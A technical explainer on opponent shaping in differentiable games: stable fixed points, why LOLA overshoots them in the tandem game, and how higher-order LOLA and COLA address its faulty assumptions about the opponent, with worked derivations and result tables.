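# LOLA's arrogance and stable opponent shaping: convergence guarantees and their effect on cooperation

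## What is a stable fixed point, and why should learning agents settle there?

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a method for training machine-learning systems that affect one another, such as the two players of a repeated game. The paper of the same name (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) showed that two LOLA learners usually come to cooperate in a game where ordinary learners betray each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster et al., 2018) describes a game in which LOLA drives both players away from a good place to settle and leaves both worse off. Calling this a failure requires a standard for where learners should settle, and the 2018 paper uses the stable fixed point.

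### Differentiable games and naive learning

A machine-learning system has parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and a loss, which measures how badly it performs. Gradient descent trains the system by repeatedly computing the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moving the parameters a small step the opposite way. In a differentiable game, several learners each have their own parameters and their own smooth loss, which depends on every learner's parameters. With a single learner, the game is ordinary minimisation. Researchers call the other learners opponents, whether or not their interests conflict.

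A small example comes from the master's thesis that preceded the 2018 paper, Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*. Player 1 controls a number x and player 2 controls a number y. Their losses are

L¹ = x²/2 + 2xy and L² = y²/2 + 2xy.

Player 1 can only change x, so the only gradient it can use is the derivative of L¹ with respect to x, which is x + 2y. Similarly, player 2 uses the derivative of L² with respect to y, which is y + 2x. Stacking the two gives the simultaneous gradient, ξ = (x + 2y, y + 2x).

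In naive learning, each player steps against its own entry of ξ. If θ is the vector of all players' parameters, one step replaces θ with θ − αξ, where α is the learning rate. Players may have different learning rates, but a shared one shortens the notation and changes none of the results. The rule is naive because player 1 computes its step as if y were fixed, while player 2 is changing y at the same time.

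How much that matters depends on the derivatives of ξ, which form the game Hessian H. In the example, H has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its diagonal entries are the curvature of each player's loss in its own parameter. Its off-diagonal entries, collected in the matrix H_o with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), represent the interaction between the players. If y rises by one unit, player 1's gradient rises by two. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-diagonal entry as a measure of how one player's decision changes another's marginal incentive. When each player has many parameters, the entries become blocks, and nothing else changes. LOLA and the methods that repair it all correct the naive step with terms that contain H_o.

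The Hessian of a single loss is always symmetric, but the Hessian of a game usually isn't, because its two off-diagonal entries come from different losses. This asymmetry causes much of the difficulty of learning in games.

### A game in which naive learning never arrives

The standard example of this problem is the cyclic game, with losses L¹ = xy and L² = −xy, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The simultaneous gradient is ξ = (y, −x), which is zero only at the origin, and H has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The diagonal of H is zero, so H_o = H.

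One naive step takes the players from (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx). Squaring and adding the new coordinates, the cross terms −2αxy and +2αxy cancel, and what remains is

(1 + α²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α². This factor exceeds 1 for any positive learning rate, so the players move outward forever, and a smaller learning rate only slows them down. With α = 0.1, the squared distance grows by only one per cent per step, but after a hundred steps the players are about 64 per cent farther from the origin than when they began.

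Letcher shows that the cyclic game is equivalent to matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins agree and the other wins if they differ. If p is a player's probability of showing heads, substituting x = 2p − 1 for one player and y = 2p − 1 for the other turns the expected losses into xy and −xy. The origin is then the solution in which both play heads half the time. Foerster and colleagues trained naive learners on the repeated version of matching pennies with exact gradients, and none of their 50 runs ended at this solution.

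Splitting H in two shows why the players circle. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) wrote H as the sum of a symmetric part S = (H + Hᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (H − Hᵀ)/2. Suppose the players start at a small displacement δ from a point where ξ = 0 and follow −ξ in infinitely small steps. By the formula of Mahesh and colleagues, half their squared distance from that point then changes at the rate −δᵀSδ. The antisymmetric part drops out because it only turns the players around the point. In the cyclic game S is zero, so infinitely small steps trace a circle. Actual steps have a length, so each one runs along the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle.

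Potential games are at the other extreme. A is zero everywhere and ξ is the gradient of a single shared function, so naive learning is gradient descent on that function. A survey table in *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026) lists gradient dynamics as converging in potential games and cycling in zero-sum ones. Most games of interest mix the two parts.

### From Nash equilibria to stable fixed points

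In game theory, the usual answer is that players should end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its loss by changing only its own parameters. For neural networks, this definition has to be local, covering only small changes, because gradient methods cannot be expected to find the global minimum of even one complicated loss.

Letcher and colleagues rejected Nash equilibrium as the answer because of a simple game in which both players' losses equal xy. The origin is a global Nash equilibrium, since when y is zero, player 1's loss is zero whatever x is, and the same holds for player 2 when x is zero. Yet if x rises from zero while y falls by the same amount, both losses become −x² and keep falling without limit. Neither player can lower the losses from the origin alone, but any small joint move in the right direction is enough to start the decline. A method guaranteed to reach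 every Nash equilibrium would have to bring the players to the origin and hold them there.

The origin of this game is a borderline case of a Nash equilibrium, since a player who moves alone loses nothing. In the thesis game, with losses x²/2 + 2xy and y²/2 + 2xy, a player who moves alone from the origin is strictly worse off, so the origin is a strict Nash equilibrium. However, both losses equal −3x²/2 along the line y = −x, so both players again do better the farther they move from the origin along this line.

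The behaviour of H singles out these points. A fixed point is a point where ξ = 0, so a naive step leaves the players in place. Near a fixed point, ξ is approximately Hδ, and a naive step turns the displacement δ into (I − αH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. If δ lies along an eigenvector of H, a direction that H only scales by a factor λ (the eigenvalue), the step multiplies δ by 1 − αλ. If λ is negative, this multiplier is larger than 1 and the players move away. For the game where both losses are xy, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the players approach the origin along the diagonal and leave it along the anti-diagonal, where their losses are lower. A strict saddle is a fixed point where H has at least one eigenvalue with a negative real part, and both origins just described are strict saddles.

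A stable fixed point (SFP) is a fixed point where H is positive semi-definite, meaning uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every direction u. The formula for the rate of change of distance then implies that, to first order, infinitely small naive steps from nearby never move the players farther from the fixed point. With one learner and an invertible H, SFPs are the local minima that the second-derivative test detects. Letcher and colleagues say they chose this definition mainly because it extends the idea of a local minimum to several losses.

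"Stable" describes H and doesn't guarantee that naive learning will converge. The origin of the cyclic game is an SFP because uᵀHu is zero for every u there, yet naive learning spirals away from it. The eigenvalues of H are i and −i, so each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + α²), which agrees with the earlier result. Letcher and colleagues require H to be only positive semi-definite, rather than positive definite, so that the class includes this point. They think a good method should converge there and regard naive learning's failure as a defect of naive learning.

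Two technical points about the definition affect how to read the later theorems.

- The convergence results also assume that H is invertible at the SFP. The single loss y², as a function of x and y, shows why. Gradient descent from (x₀, y₀) ends at (x₀, 0), and so it almost never reaches the minimum at (0, 0), because H is flat in the x direction.
- Balduzzi and co-authors, and Letcher in the thesis, demanded that H be positive semi-definite in a whole neighbourhood of the point. The 2018 paper on stable opponent shaping asks for it only at the point itself. The older version makes every SFP a Nash equilibrium; the newer version, which is the one in use from here on, does not.

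With the newer definition, neither class contains the other. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a game with losses x³ + xy and −xy. The origin is an SFP, with the same H as in the cyclic game, but player 1 can lower its loss by moving x slightly below zero. The paper defends the definition by arguing that this gain would not last, because the xy terms dominate near the origin and player 2's response would punish the deviation. Unstable fixed points, where H is negative definite, are a subset of strict saddles, as the 2018 paper proves, but the 2019 paper states the inclusion in reverse. In the game with both losses equal to xy, for example, the origin is a strict saddle but not an unstable fixed point, because H has one positive eigenvalue there.

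Some fixed points are neither SFPs nor strict saddles. One example is the origin in a game with losses x²/2 + 4xy and y²/2. H has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), and both its eigenvalues are 1, so the origin is not a strict saddle and naive learning converges to it. But uᵀHu is −2 for u = (1, −1), so the origin is not an SFP either, and guarantees about SFPs do not cover points like it.

The two solution concepts differ in which part of H they use. Mahesh and colleagues note that whether a point is a local Nash equilibrium depends only on the players' own blocks on the diagonal, while the stability of gradient play depends on the whole matrix. Because the local Nash test ignores H_o, it cannot detect that two players would gain by moving together.

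Stable fixed points are also a more practical target. A gradient method can compute ξ and H at its current parameters, so one can hope to prove convergence to points that ξ and H define. Convergence to all Nash equilibria is much harder to guarantee. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2003 result of Hart and Mas-Colell: if each player knows only its own payoffs and the history of play, no learning rule can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the equilibrium is unique. The paper also describes a simple zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs on a box, where the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for equilibrium form a closed loop plus one isolated point. No continuous deterministic rule that leaves all of these points fixed can make the whole set a stable attractor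 from every starting position. This obstacle arises at the edges of the box and concerns global convergence, so it does not affect the local guarantees that Letcher and colleagues sought for SFPs in unbounded parameter spaces, but it does support their view that "reach the Nash equilibria" was the wrong specification.

An SFP is not necessarily good for the players. The examples show that some Nash equilibria are bad places to stop, not that SFPs are good ones, and Letcher concedes in the thesis that the concept is imperfect. Later theory is partly encouraging. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study equilibria in which players randomise. They prove that if such an equilibrium is stable in a strong sense throughout a neighbourhood, no nearby joint deviation makes everyone better off. The theorem leaves out any part of a player's payoff that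 the player cannot influence. It also does not extend to equilibria in which every player has one clearly best action. So and Ma note that around those equilibria, learning can settle on outcomes that are bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the game on which LOLA made its name. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with player 1's first:

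| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates, −2 rather than −3 if the other defects). Both players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

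Repetition changes this, because players can respond to earlier rounds. The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) goes on indefinitely, and a discount factor, 0.96 in these experiments, makes each round count slightly less than the one before. Each player has a memory-one policy, which depends only on the last round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Two players therefore make a differentiable game with ten parameters, in which each player's loss is the negative of its long-run payoff.

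A player who always defects sets all five probabilities of cooperating to zero. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium, and each gets −2 per round. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players are also in a Nash equilibrium, and they cooperate forever and get −1 each per round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −1.92. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 0 and then −3, instead of the −1 and −1 from steady cooperation. With these payoffs, mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium for any discount factor of one half or more.

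Naive learners nevertheless end up defecting. Foerster and colleagues report an average payoff of −1.98 per round over 50 training runs with exact gradients. Training starts off in that direction because, against an opponent who cooperates at random without regard to the past, defecting earns one point more than cooperating in every round and is never punished. The gradient of a player who treats the opponent as fixed therefore points towards defection, and once both players have moved that way, neither has any cooperation left to reward.

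The same thing happens to far larger learners. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-source language models with naive multi-agent reinforcement learning on the IPD and two games about dividing items. They replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters so that the models could not recognise the game. The models began with cooperative tendencies from their earlier training, but average rewards in all three games converged to the level of greedy play.

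Under LOLA, each learner also accounts for how its own parameters will change the opponent's next learning step. Foerster and colleagues measured an average payoff of −1.06 per round for LOLA learners in the IPD, close to the −1 of permanent cooperation.

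## How does LOLA push players away from a stable fixed point?

A naive learner computes its step as if its opponent stood still. A LOLA learner assumes instead that the opponent is about to take one naive step, and it minimises its loss as it will be after that step. With two players, player 1 therefore replaces its loss L¹(θ¹, θ²) with

L¹(θ¹, θ² − α∇₂L²).

Here ∇₂L² is the gradient of player 2's loss with respect to player 2's parameters, so −α∇₂L² is the step that player 1 predicts player 2 will take. Player 2 does the same with the roles exchanged. The α inside the formula is the look-ahead rate, the step size that player 1 attributes to player 2. It can differ from the learning rate at which the players actually move, but α will stand for both until the difference matters.

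### The three parts of the update

Because the predicted step is small, a first-order expansion approximates the new objective by

L¹ − α∇₂L¹ · ∇₂L².

Player 2's next step moves its parameters against ∇₂L². If ∇₂L¹ points the same way as ∇₂L², their dot product is positive and the step also lowers player 1's loss. Minimising the whole expression therefore leads player 1 to parameters where its loss is low and player 2's next step will lower it further.

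Both gradients in the product depend on θ¹, so the product rule yields two terms, and player 1's LOLA gradient has three parts:

∇₁L¹ − α(∇₁₂L¹)∇₂L² − α(∇₁₂L²)∇₂L¹.

The symbol ∇₁₂ means a second derivative, taken once in each player's parameters.

- ∇₁L¹ is the naive gradient.
- −α(∇₁₂L¹)∇₂L² corrects the naive gradient for the opponent's predicted movement. With it, player 1 follows roughly the slope it will face once player 2 has moved.
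- −α(∇₁₂L²)∇₂L¹ does the shaping. The factor ∇₁₂L² measures how a change in player 1's parameters alters player 2's gradient, and so player 2's next step. The factor ∇₂L¹ measures how much player 1's loss depends on where player 2 goes.

Foerster and colleagues left the correction for the opponent's movement out of the original LOLA to concentrate on shaping. Letcher and colleagues put it back, and their remedy for LOLA's failure depends on it. The correction seems to matter little for LOLA itself, because Letcher reports in the thesis that results on iterated games were virtually identical to those of the original version.

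Stacking the two players' gradients gives the vector form of LOLA,

(I − αH_o)ξ − αχ.

The simultaneous gradient ξ contains the naive gradients, −αH_oξ contains the corrections for the opponent's movement, and χ is the shaping term. For two players, χ has the entries (∇₁₂L²)∇₂L¹ and (∇₂₁L¹)∇₁L². With more players, each entry sums such products over that player's opponents, so in general χ = diag(H_oᵀ∇L).

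### What remains at a fixed point

At a fixed point ξ is zero, so the naive gradients and the corrections both disappear, leaving only −αχ in the LOLA gradient. A LOLA step subtracts α times this gradient, so it moves the players from θ to θ + α²χ. They stay at θ only if χ is also zero.

χ can be nonzero at a fixed point. Each player's gradient with respect to its own parameters is zero there (∇₁L¹ = 0 and ∇₂L² = 0), but player 1's entry in χ contains ∇₂L¹, the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's loss, which need not be zero. If player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's parameters and can influence player 2's gradient, LOLA moves player 1 away from the point. This also happens at stable fixed points (SFPs).

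Pushing players away from a fixed point is a failure only if they end up somewhere worse, and the push can help them. Letcher constructed a "logistic game" with a good SFP near (5, 5), where each player's loss is about −3.86, and a bad one near (−5, −5), where each loss is about 0.09. The origin, which lies between them, is a strict saddle where χ equals (0.5, 0.5), so the leftover term moves both players towards the good SFP. In 300 runs from random points near the origin, LOLA reached the good SFP every time, while naive learning reached it in 49 per cent of runs.

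### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues designed the tandem game to show that this can happen. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and push their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if one rider pedals forwards about as hard as the other pedals backwards, so both losses contain (x + y)². Each rider also finds it easier to pedal forwards:

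L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y.

Most of the analysis depends only on the sum s = x + y. Both naive gradients are 2(s − 1), so the fixed points form the line s = 1. Every entry of H is 2, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. H is therefore positive semi-definite everywhere, which makes all the fixed points stable. Naive learning converges to this line when α = 0.1, because each step multiplies the gap s − 1 by 1 − 4α = 0.6.

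Suppose two LOLA players start on the line, say at x = y = 1/2. Player 1's loss rises with y at the rate 2s = 2, so player 1 would gain if y fell. Player 2's gradient rises by 2 for each unit of x, so a naive player 2 would respond to a larger x by lowering y. Player 1's entry in χ is the product of these two numbers, 4, so player 1 raises x. The game is symmetric, so player 2 raises y for the same reason. With α = 0.1, each parameter grows by α² × 4 = 0.04, and s goes from 1 to 1.08.

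Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant because each player accelerates, assuming that the other will give way. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) gives the same account of the game. Neither player gives way, because neither is the naive learner that LOLA assumes its opponent to be.

Away from the line, χ is (4s, 4s), and the three parts of each player's LOLA gradient are

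2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)].

Each player subtracts α times this quantity from its parameter, so the sum changes by twice as much. At α = 0.1, one step of LOLA is

s → 0.76s + 0.32.

Starting from 1, the sum runs through 1.08, 1.141 and 1.187 and approaches 4/3, covering 24 per cent of the remaining distance at each step. The players do not stop because their own gradients have vanished. At s = 4/3 each naive gradient is 0.667 and by itself would make the player ease off. The correction for the opponent's movement contributes −0.133 and the shaping term −0.533, and the three numbers cancel. In general LOLA comes to rest at

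s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

### How much the players lose

The two entries of the LOLA gradient are equal, so x and y always change by the same amount and the difference d = x − y never changes. The same is true of naive learning. In terms of s and d, the losses are

L¹ = s² − s − d and L² = s² − s + d.

From any given starting point, the two methods end with the same d, so each player's losses under them differ only in s² − s. This term is 0 at s = 1, where naive learning ends, and 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9 at s = 4/3, where LOLA ends. Each player's loss is therefore 4/9 higher under LOLA. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times at α = 0.1 from random starts near the origin, and LOLA's average loss was 4/9, matching the formula.

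The same formula shows that, for any point where LOLA comes to rest, the SFP with the same d is better for both players. The appendix to the 2018 paper gives a looser argument for this. It compares player 1's loss at (x, y) with its loss at the SFP (x, 1 − x), and treats player 2 "similarly", which means using the SFP (1 − y, y). These are different points, so the comparison doesn't show that any single SFP is better for both players. At α = 0.1, every SFP whose d is within 4/9 of the players' own d is better for both. SFPs farther along the line are better for one player and worse for the other.

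For any given d, both players' losses are lowest at s = 1/2, where s² − s is smallest and each loss is 1/4 lower than at the SFP. From s = 1, two LOLA players could both gain by lowering s toward 1/2, but they raise it instead.

Three features of the example might seem to be responsible for the failure, and none of them is.

The SFPs form a line, so H is not invertible, but the convergence theorems for other methods assume an invertible H. Adding x²/10 to player 1's loss and y²/10 to player 2's makes H invertible and leaves a single SFP at x = y = 0.476, where each loss is −0.02. At α = 0.1, LOLA instead converges to x = y = 0.625, where each loss is 0.35.

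The correction for the opponent's movement is not to blame either, since the original LOLA without it also leaves the line. Nor is the first-order expansion. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, use the name "exact LOLA" for the version that differentiates the full objective without expanding it, and this version overshoots by nearly as much. The results for the unmodified tandem game at α = 0.1 are:

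| Version of LOLA | Sum s at rest | Extra loss per player |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts, first-order expansion | 1.333 | 0.444 |
| Original, without the correction for the opponent's movement | 1.250 | 0.313 |
| Exact, without the expansion | 1.313 | 0.410 |

Letcher's thesis calls an earlier version of the game the "humility game", with losses (x + y)²/2 − 10x and (x + y)²/2 − 10y. The symmetric stable fixed point is x = y = 5, where both players have zero loss. At α = 0.05, LOLA's symmetric fixed point is about x = y = 5.28, where each player has a loss of about 3.

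### Smaller and larger rates

Each player's extra loss in the tandem game is 2α(1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)², which is about 0.02 at α = 0.01, 0.44 at α = 0.1 and 6 at α = 0.2. Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that a small α makes the harm negligible, but reject this as a solution because learning would be very slow.

That objection applies when the look-ahead rate and the learning rate are the same number. If they are separate, the look-ahead rate alone determines where the players settle, and the learning rate affects how fast they get there. A small look-ahead rate with an ordinary learning rate would then do little harm without slowing the players down. But it would also shrink the shaping term, making LOLA almost the same as naive learning, so the thesis suggests that practitioners may want to set the look-ahead rate as high as 1, following Foerster and colleagues.

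In the tandem game, LOLA diverges when the look-ahead rate α is 1. The appendix to the 2018 paper says that the rest point, (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α), exceeds 1 for every positive α, but this is true only when α is below 1/4, because the ratio minus 1 equals 2α/(1 − 4α). At exactly 1/4 there is no rest point, and both players accelerate at a constant rate forever. Above 1/4 the rest point is below 1, and LOLA moves away from it. With both rates at 1/2, for example, each step triples s. Players who start at s = 1 go to 3 and then 9, and their average loss rises from 0 to 6 to 72.

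The paper's conclusion about LOLA therefore still holds after the correction. When the look-ahead rate is below 1/4, the players settle at a point that is worse for both than an SFP. At 1/4 or above, their losses grow without limit unless they start exactly on the rest point. Reducing the learning rate doesn't help, because the threshold depends only on the look-ahead rate. In an experiment by Willi and colleagues with a look-ahead rate of 1, LOLA diverged in this game.

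The threshold of 1/4 applies to the expanded version of LOLA. Exact LOLA has its fixed point at s = 1 + 2α/(1 − 2α)², which is above 1 for every positive α except 1/2, where there is no fixed point. With equal rates, exact LOLA also diverges once α exceeds about 0.88.

### LOLA's rest points are not fixed points of the game

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article about a later method, correctly says that LOLA converges in the tandem game to points that are suboptimal for both players, but it wrongly calls them "unstable fixed points". A fixed point requires ξ = 0, and at LOLA's rest point for α = 0.1 both entries of ξ are 2/3. If the two players switched to naive learning there, they would leave at once and return to the line s = 1. The tandem game has no unstable fixed points, because H is positive semi-definite everywhere.

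Naive learning and LOLA both avoid unstable fixed points. Letcher proves that LOLA, from a random start and with a small enough α, almost surely does not converge to one. An algorithm could satisfy that guarantee and still be arrogant. A remedy must also ensure that the algorithm stops only at fixed points of the game, a guarantee LOLA lacks.

### Games in which the shaping term is harmless

In two classes of games, χ vanishes wherever ξ does.

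In a two-player zero-sum game, L¹ = −L², so ∇₂L¹ = −∇₂L². At a fixed point ∇₂L² is zero, so ∇₂L¹ is zero too, and player 1 gains nothing, to first order, from changing player 2's parameters. Letcher shows that substituting ∇₂L¹ = −∇₂L² into χ gives χ = −H_oᵀξ. The same holds if the losses add up to any constant.

In a fully cooperative game, all players have the same loss, so ∇₂L¹ = ∇₂L² and the shaping term becomes χ = H_oξ for any number of players. The LOLA gradient simplifies to (I − 2αH_o)ξ, so shaping only doubles the correction for the opponents' movement.

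Removing two terms from the tandem game shows how LOLA can push players away from an SFP outside these classes. If both riders' losses were just (x + y)², the game would be fully cooperative. Its SFPs would lie on the line s = 0, where χ = (4s, 4s) is also zero, so LOLA would not move players off them. The terms −2x and −2y, which represent each rider's private preference for pedalling forwards, move the SFPs to s = 1. They do not change χ, because neither rider's loss contains the other's private term. The shaping term χ is therefore still zero only at s = 0, and non-zero at every SFP of the tandem game.

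Staying at a fixed point is easier than reaching one, and the thesis proves that LOLA does both in these classes. For small enough α, it converges locally to SFPs, provided that H is invertible there. In the cyclic game, with losses xy and −xy, naive learning spirals outwards, while a LOLA step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴, according to a formula from Willi and colleagues. With α = 0.1 this factor is 0.970, so after a hundred steps LOLA players are at about 22 per cent of their original distance. Once α exceeds about 0.87, LOLA players spiral outwards too. In iterated matching pennies, which is also zero-sum, Letcher found that LOLA reached the equilibrium in all 300 runs and naive learning in none.

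These results do not cover the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which belongs to neither class. Letcher notes that reinforcement learners usually observe only their losses at the current parameters, and cannot infer from them that a game is zero-sum or cooperative. Even knowing every naive gradient would not be enough. If player 1's loss in the cyclic game changes from xy to xy − y, and player 2's from −xy to −xy + x, then ξ and H stay the same, since each player's new term depends only on the opponent's parameter. But the game is no longer zero-sum, χ at the origin changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and LOLA leaves an SFP to which it previously converged.

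## Which of LOLA's assumptions causes the arrogance?

LOLA's update formula contains two assumptions about the opponent, and both are false when two LOLA learners meet.

- **The naive-opponent assumption.** Player 1 predicts that player 2 will take the naive step −α∇₂L². Player 2 actually takes a LOLA step.
- **The instant-reaction assumption.** Player 1 treats the predicted step as a function of its own new parameters, as if player 2 would see them before moving. Both players move at the same time, so player 2 can react only at its next step.

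In the thesis, Letcher blames both assumptions, but they require different fixes. LOLA needs a better model of the opponent if the naive-opponent assumption is the cause, but a better model will not help if the cause is the instant-reaction assumption.

LOLA players mispredict each other's moves in the tandem game, where s = x + y and the stable fixed points (SFPs) lie on the line s = 1. At the SFP x = y = 1/2, with α = 0.1, player 1 predicts that player 2 will stay where it is, but player 2 raises y by 0.04. At LOLA's rest point, s = 4/3, each player predicts at every step that the other will lower its parameter by 0.067, but neither moves, and the LOLA update never compares the prediction with what happened.

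### LOLA against a naive learner

The naive-opponent assumption is true when the opponent is a naive learner. Suppose that player 1 uses LOLA in the tandem game and player 2 learns naively, both with α = 0.1. In one step, x changes by −0.2(0.6s − 0.8) and y by −0.2(s − 1), so the sum follows

s → 0.68s + 0.36.

The sum s settles at 1.125, but x keeps rising by 0.025 a step and y keeps falling by 0.025. Since L¹ = s² − 2x and L² = s² − 2y, the LOLA player's loss falls by 0.05 at every step, without limit, and the naive player's loss rises by the same amount.

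The table gives both players' losses, player 1's first, after 100 steps from x = y = 1/2. The figures come from applying the update rules directly, not from a published experiment.

| | Player 2 learns naively | Player 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 learns naively** | 0, 0 | 5.11, −4.83 |
| **Player 1 uses LOLA** | −4.83, 5.11 | 0.44, 0.44 |

Player 1 does better with LOLA whichever method player 2 uses, but both players do worse if both use LOLA than if both learn naively. The choice of learning method is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which using LOLA is defection. From this starting point, the losses follow this order from the fourth step onwards.

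The instant-reaction assumption is false in this match too, because the naive player responds to each rise in x one step late. The delay does the LOLA player little harm, since it keeps raising x and the responses still arrive. Letcher gives a general reason for this. If the steps are small, the opponent's parameters barely change from one step to the next, so optimising against an immediate reaction is a good approximation to shaping the next one.

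A LOLA opponent responds less strongly than a naive one. For each unit increase in x, a naive opponent's next step in y is 0.2 lower, while a LOLA opponent's is only 0.12 lower. The LOLA opponent also adds a forward push of its own, which at s = 1 is the 0.04 that player 1 failed to predict.

The result is different in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Foerster and colleagues paired the methods against each other and measured the average payoff per round, where higher is better. Two naive learners got −1.99 each. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two LOLA learners got −1.04 each. As in the tandem game, LOLA was the better choice against either opponent, but here both players did best when both used it. Two LOLA learners are as wrong about each other in the IPD as in the tandem game, so a false belief about the opponent is not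 enough to cause harm.

### A better model of the opponent

LOLA differentiates through the opponent's learning rule, so it must assume one. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) points out that later methods such as SOS and COLA also need this assumption. The assumed rule need not be naive learning. Second-order LOLA assumes that the opponent will take a LOLA step, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order step, and so on. In self-play, the assumption is still wrong at each order. For example, a second-order learner assumes a first-order opponent but faces another second-order learner.

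Letcher tried second-order LOLA in the humility game, the earlier version of the tandem game, with α = 0.05. Ordinary LOLA ends with losses of about 2.93, compared with zero at the symmetric SFP. Second-order LOLA settles at x = y ≈ 5.23, with losses near 2.4.

Higher orders of Letcher's recursion do not eliminate the remaining loss. It is 2.50 at third order and approaches 2.49 as the order grows, even though the error in each player's prediction of the other's step approaches zero. Correcting the naive-opponent assumption therefore removes only about 15 per cent of the loss in this game.

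In a related test in the IPD, Foerster and colleagues matched a second-order learner with an ordinary LOLA learner. The second-order learner correctly assumed that its opponent used LOLA, but it scored −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA learners achieved.

The thesis also contains a variant that allows the two assumptions to be tested separately. "Soft" second-order LOLA predicts a LOLA step, as second-order LOLA does, but takes that step as given. When player 1 differentiates its loss, it holds the predicted step constant instead of letting it vary with θ¹. LookAhead does the same with a predicted naive step. The four combinations give these losses per player at the symmetric rest point of the humility game, with α = 0.05:

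| Predicted step | Player expects the step to react | Player takes the step as given |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive step** | 2.93 (LOLA) | 0 (LookAhead) |
| **LOLA step** | 2.44 (second-order LOLA) | −0.13 (soft second-order LOLA) |

Dropping the expected reaction lowers the loss by 2.93 in one row and 2.57 in the other, while changing the predicted step lowers it by at most half a point.

Soft second-order LOLA even ends slightly below zero, so both players do better than at an SFP. Each player predicts that the other is about to push forwards, so it eases off. As a result, x + y settles at 9.97 instead of the 10 reached at the SFPs, and a smaller sum is better for both players.

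Letcher proves a more general version of this. Suppose the players are at a Nash equilibrium, the matrices of mixed second derivatives are invertible, and each player's loss changes, to first order, with the other's parameters. For small enough α, one soft second-order step then lowers both losses, because each player's step goes in a direction that reduces the other's loss. The result covers only a single step from the equilibrium and doesn't guarantee where the players end up.

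### Players who predict each other correctly

Willi and colleagues asked what happens when the naive-opponent assumption is corrected completely. Let f₁ and f₂ be update functions, which give each player's step from the current parameters of both. They are consistent if

f₁(θ¹, θ²) = −α∇₁[L¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂(θ¹, θ²))]

for all parameters, and if the same equation holds with the players exchanged. Each player then makes the exact LOLA response to the step that the other really takes.

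Raising the order of LOLA indefinitely can make it consistent. Willi and colleagues prove that if the steps and their derivatives converge as the order grows, the limit is consistent. But they do not always converge. In the tandem game with α = 1, each player's step of order n, counting naive learning as order zero, is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(x + y + 1), which grows without bound.

Their own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), avoids the recursion. It represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks and trains them to make the two sides of each equation agree at randomly sampled parameters. This training requires no derivatives above second order.

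Consistent players can still abandon every SFP. The example that Willi and colleagues give is the tandem game with α = 1 and

f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1).

The equation for player 1 is easy to check. Player 1 expects y to change by −2(s + 1), which would take the sum from s to −s − 2, so its anticipated loss is (s + 2)² − 2x. The derivative of this loss with respect to x is 2(s + 2) − 2 = 2(s + 1), so a gradient descent step with α = 1 is −2(s + 1), which is f₁. The equation for player 2 holds by symmetry. At every SFP, s is 1, so both players move by −4.

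This pair does not look much like arrogance, because the players first lurch backwards. The sum goes from 1 to −7, then to 17, then to −55. Willi and colleagues give a second consistent pair for the same game and the same α, and its behaviour is more familiar:

f₁ = f₂ = −(x + y − 2)/2.

At every SFP, both players now move forwards by 1/2. The sum x + y reaches 2 in one step and stays there. Each player's loss is then 2 higher than at the SFP with the same difference x − y.

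The paper's proposition about the tandem game has two parts. First, at α = 1, there is a consistent pair that preserves no SFP. Second, for any positive α, no consistent pair of linear functions preserves more than one SFP, although every point on the line x + y = 1 is an SFP. The second part holds because a linear function that is zero at two points on this line is zero along all of it, so it must be a multiple of x + y − 1. Substituting such functions into the consistency equations leads to a contradiction.

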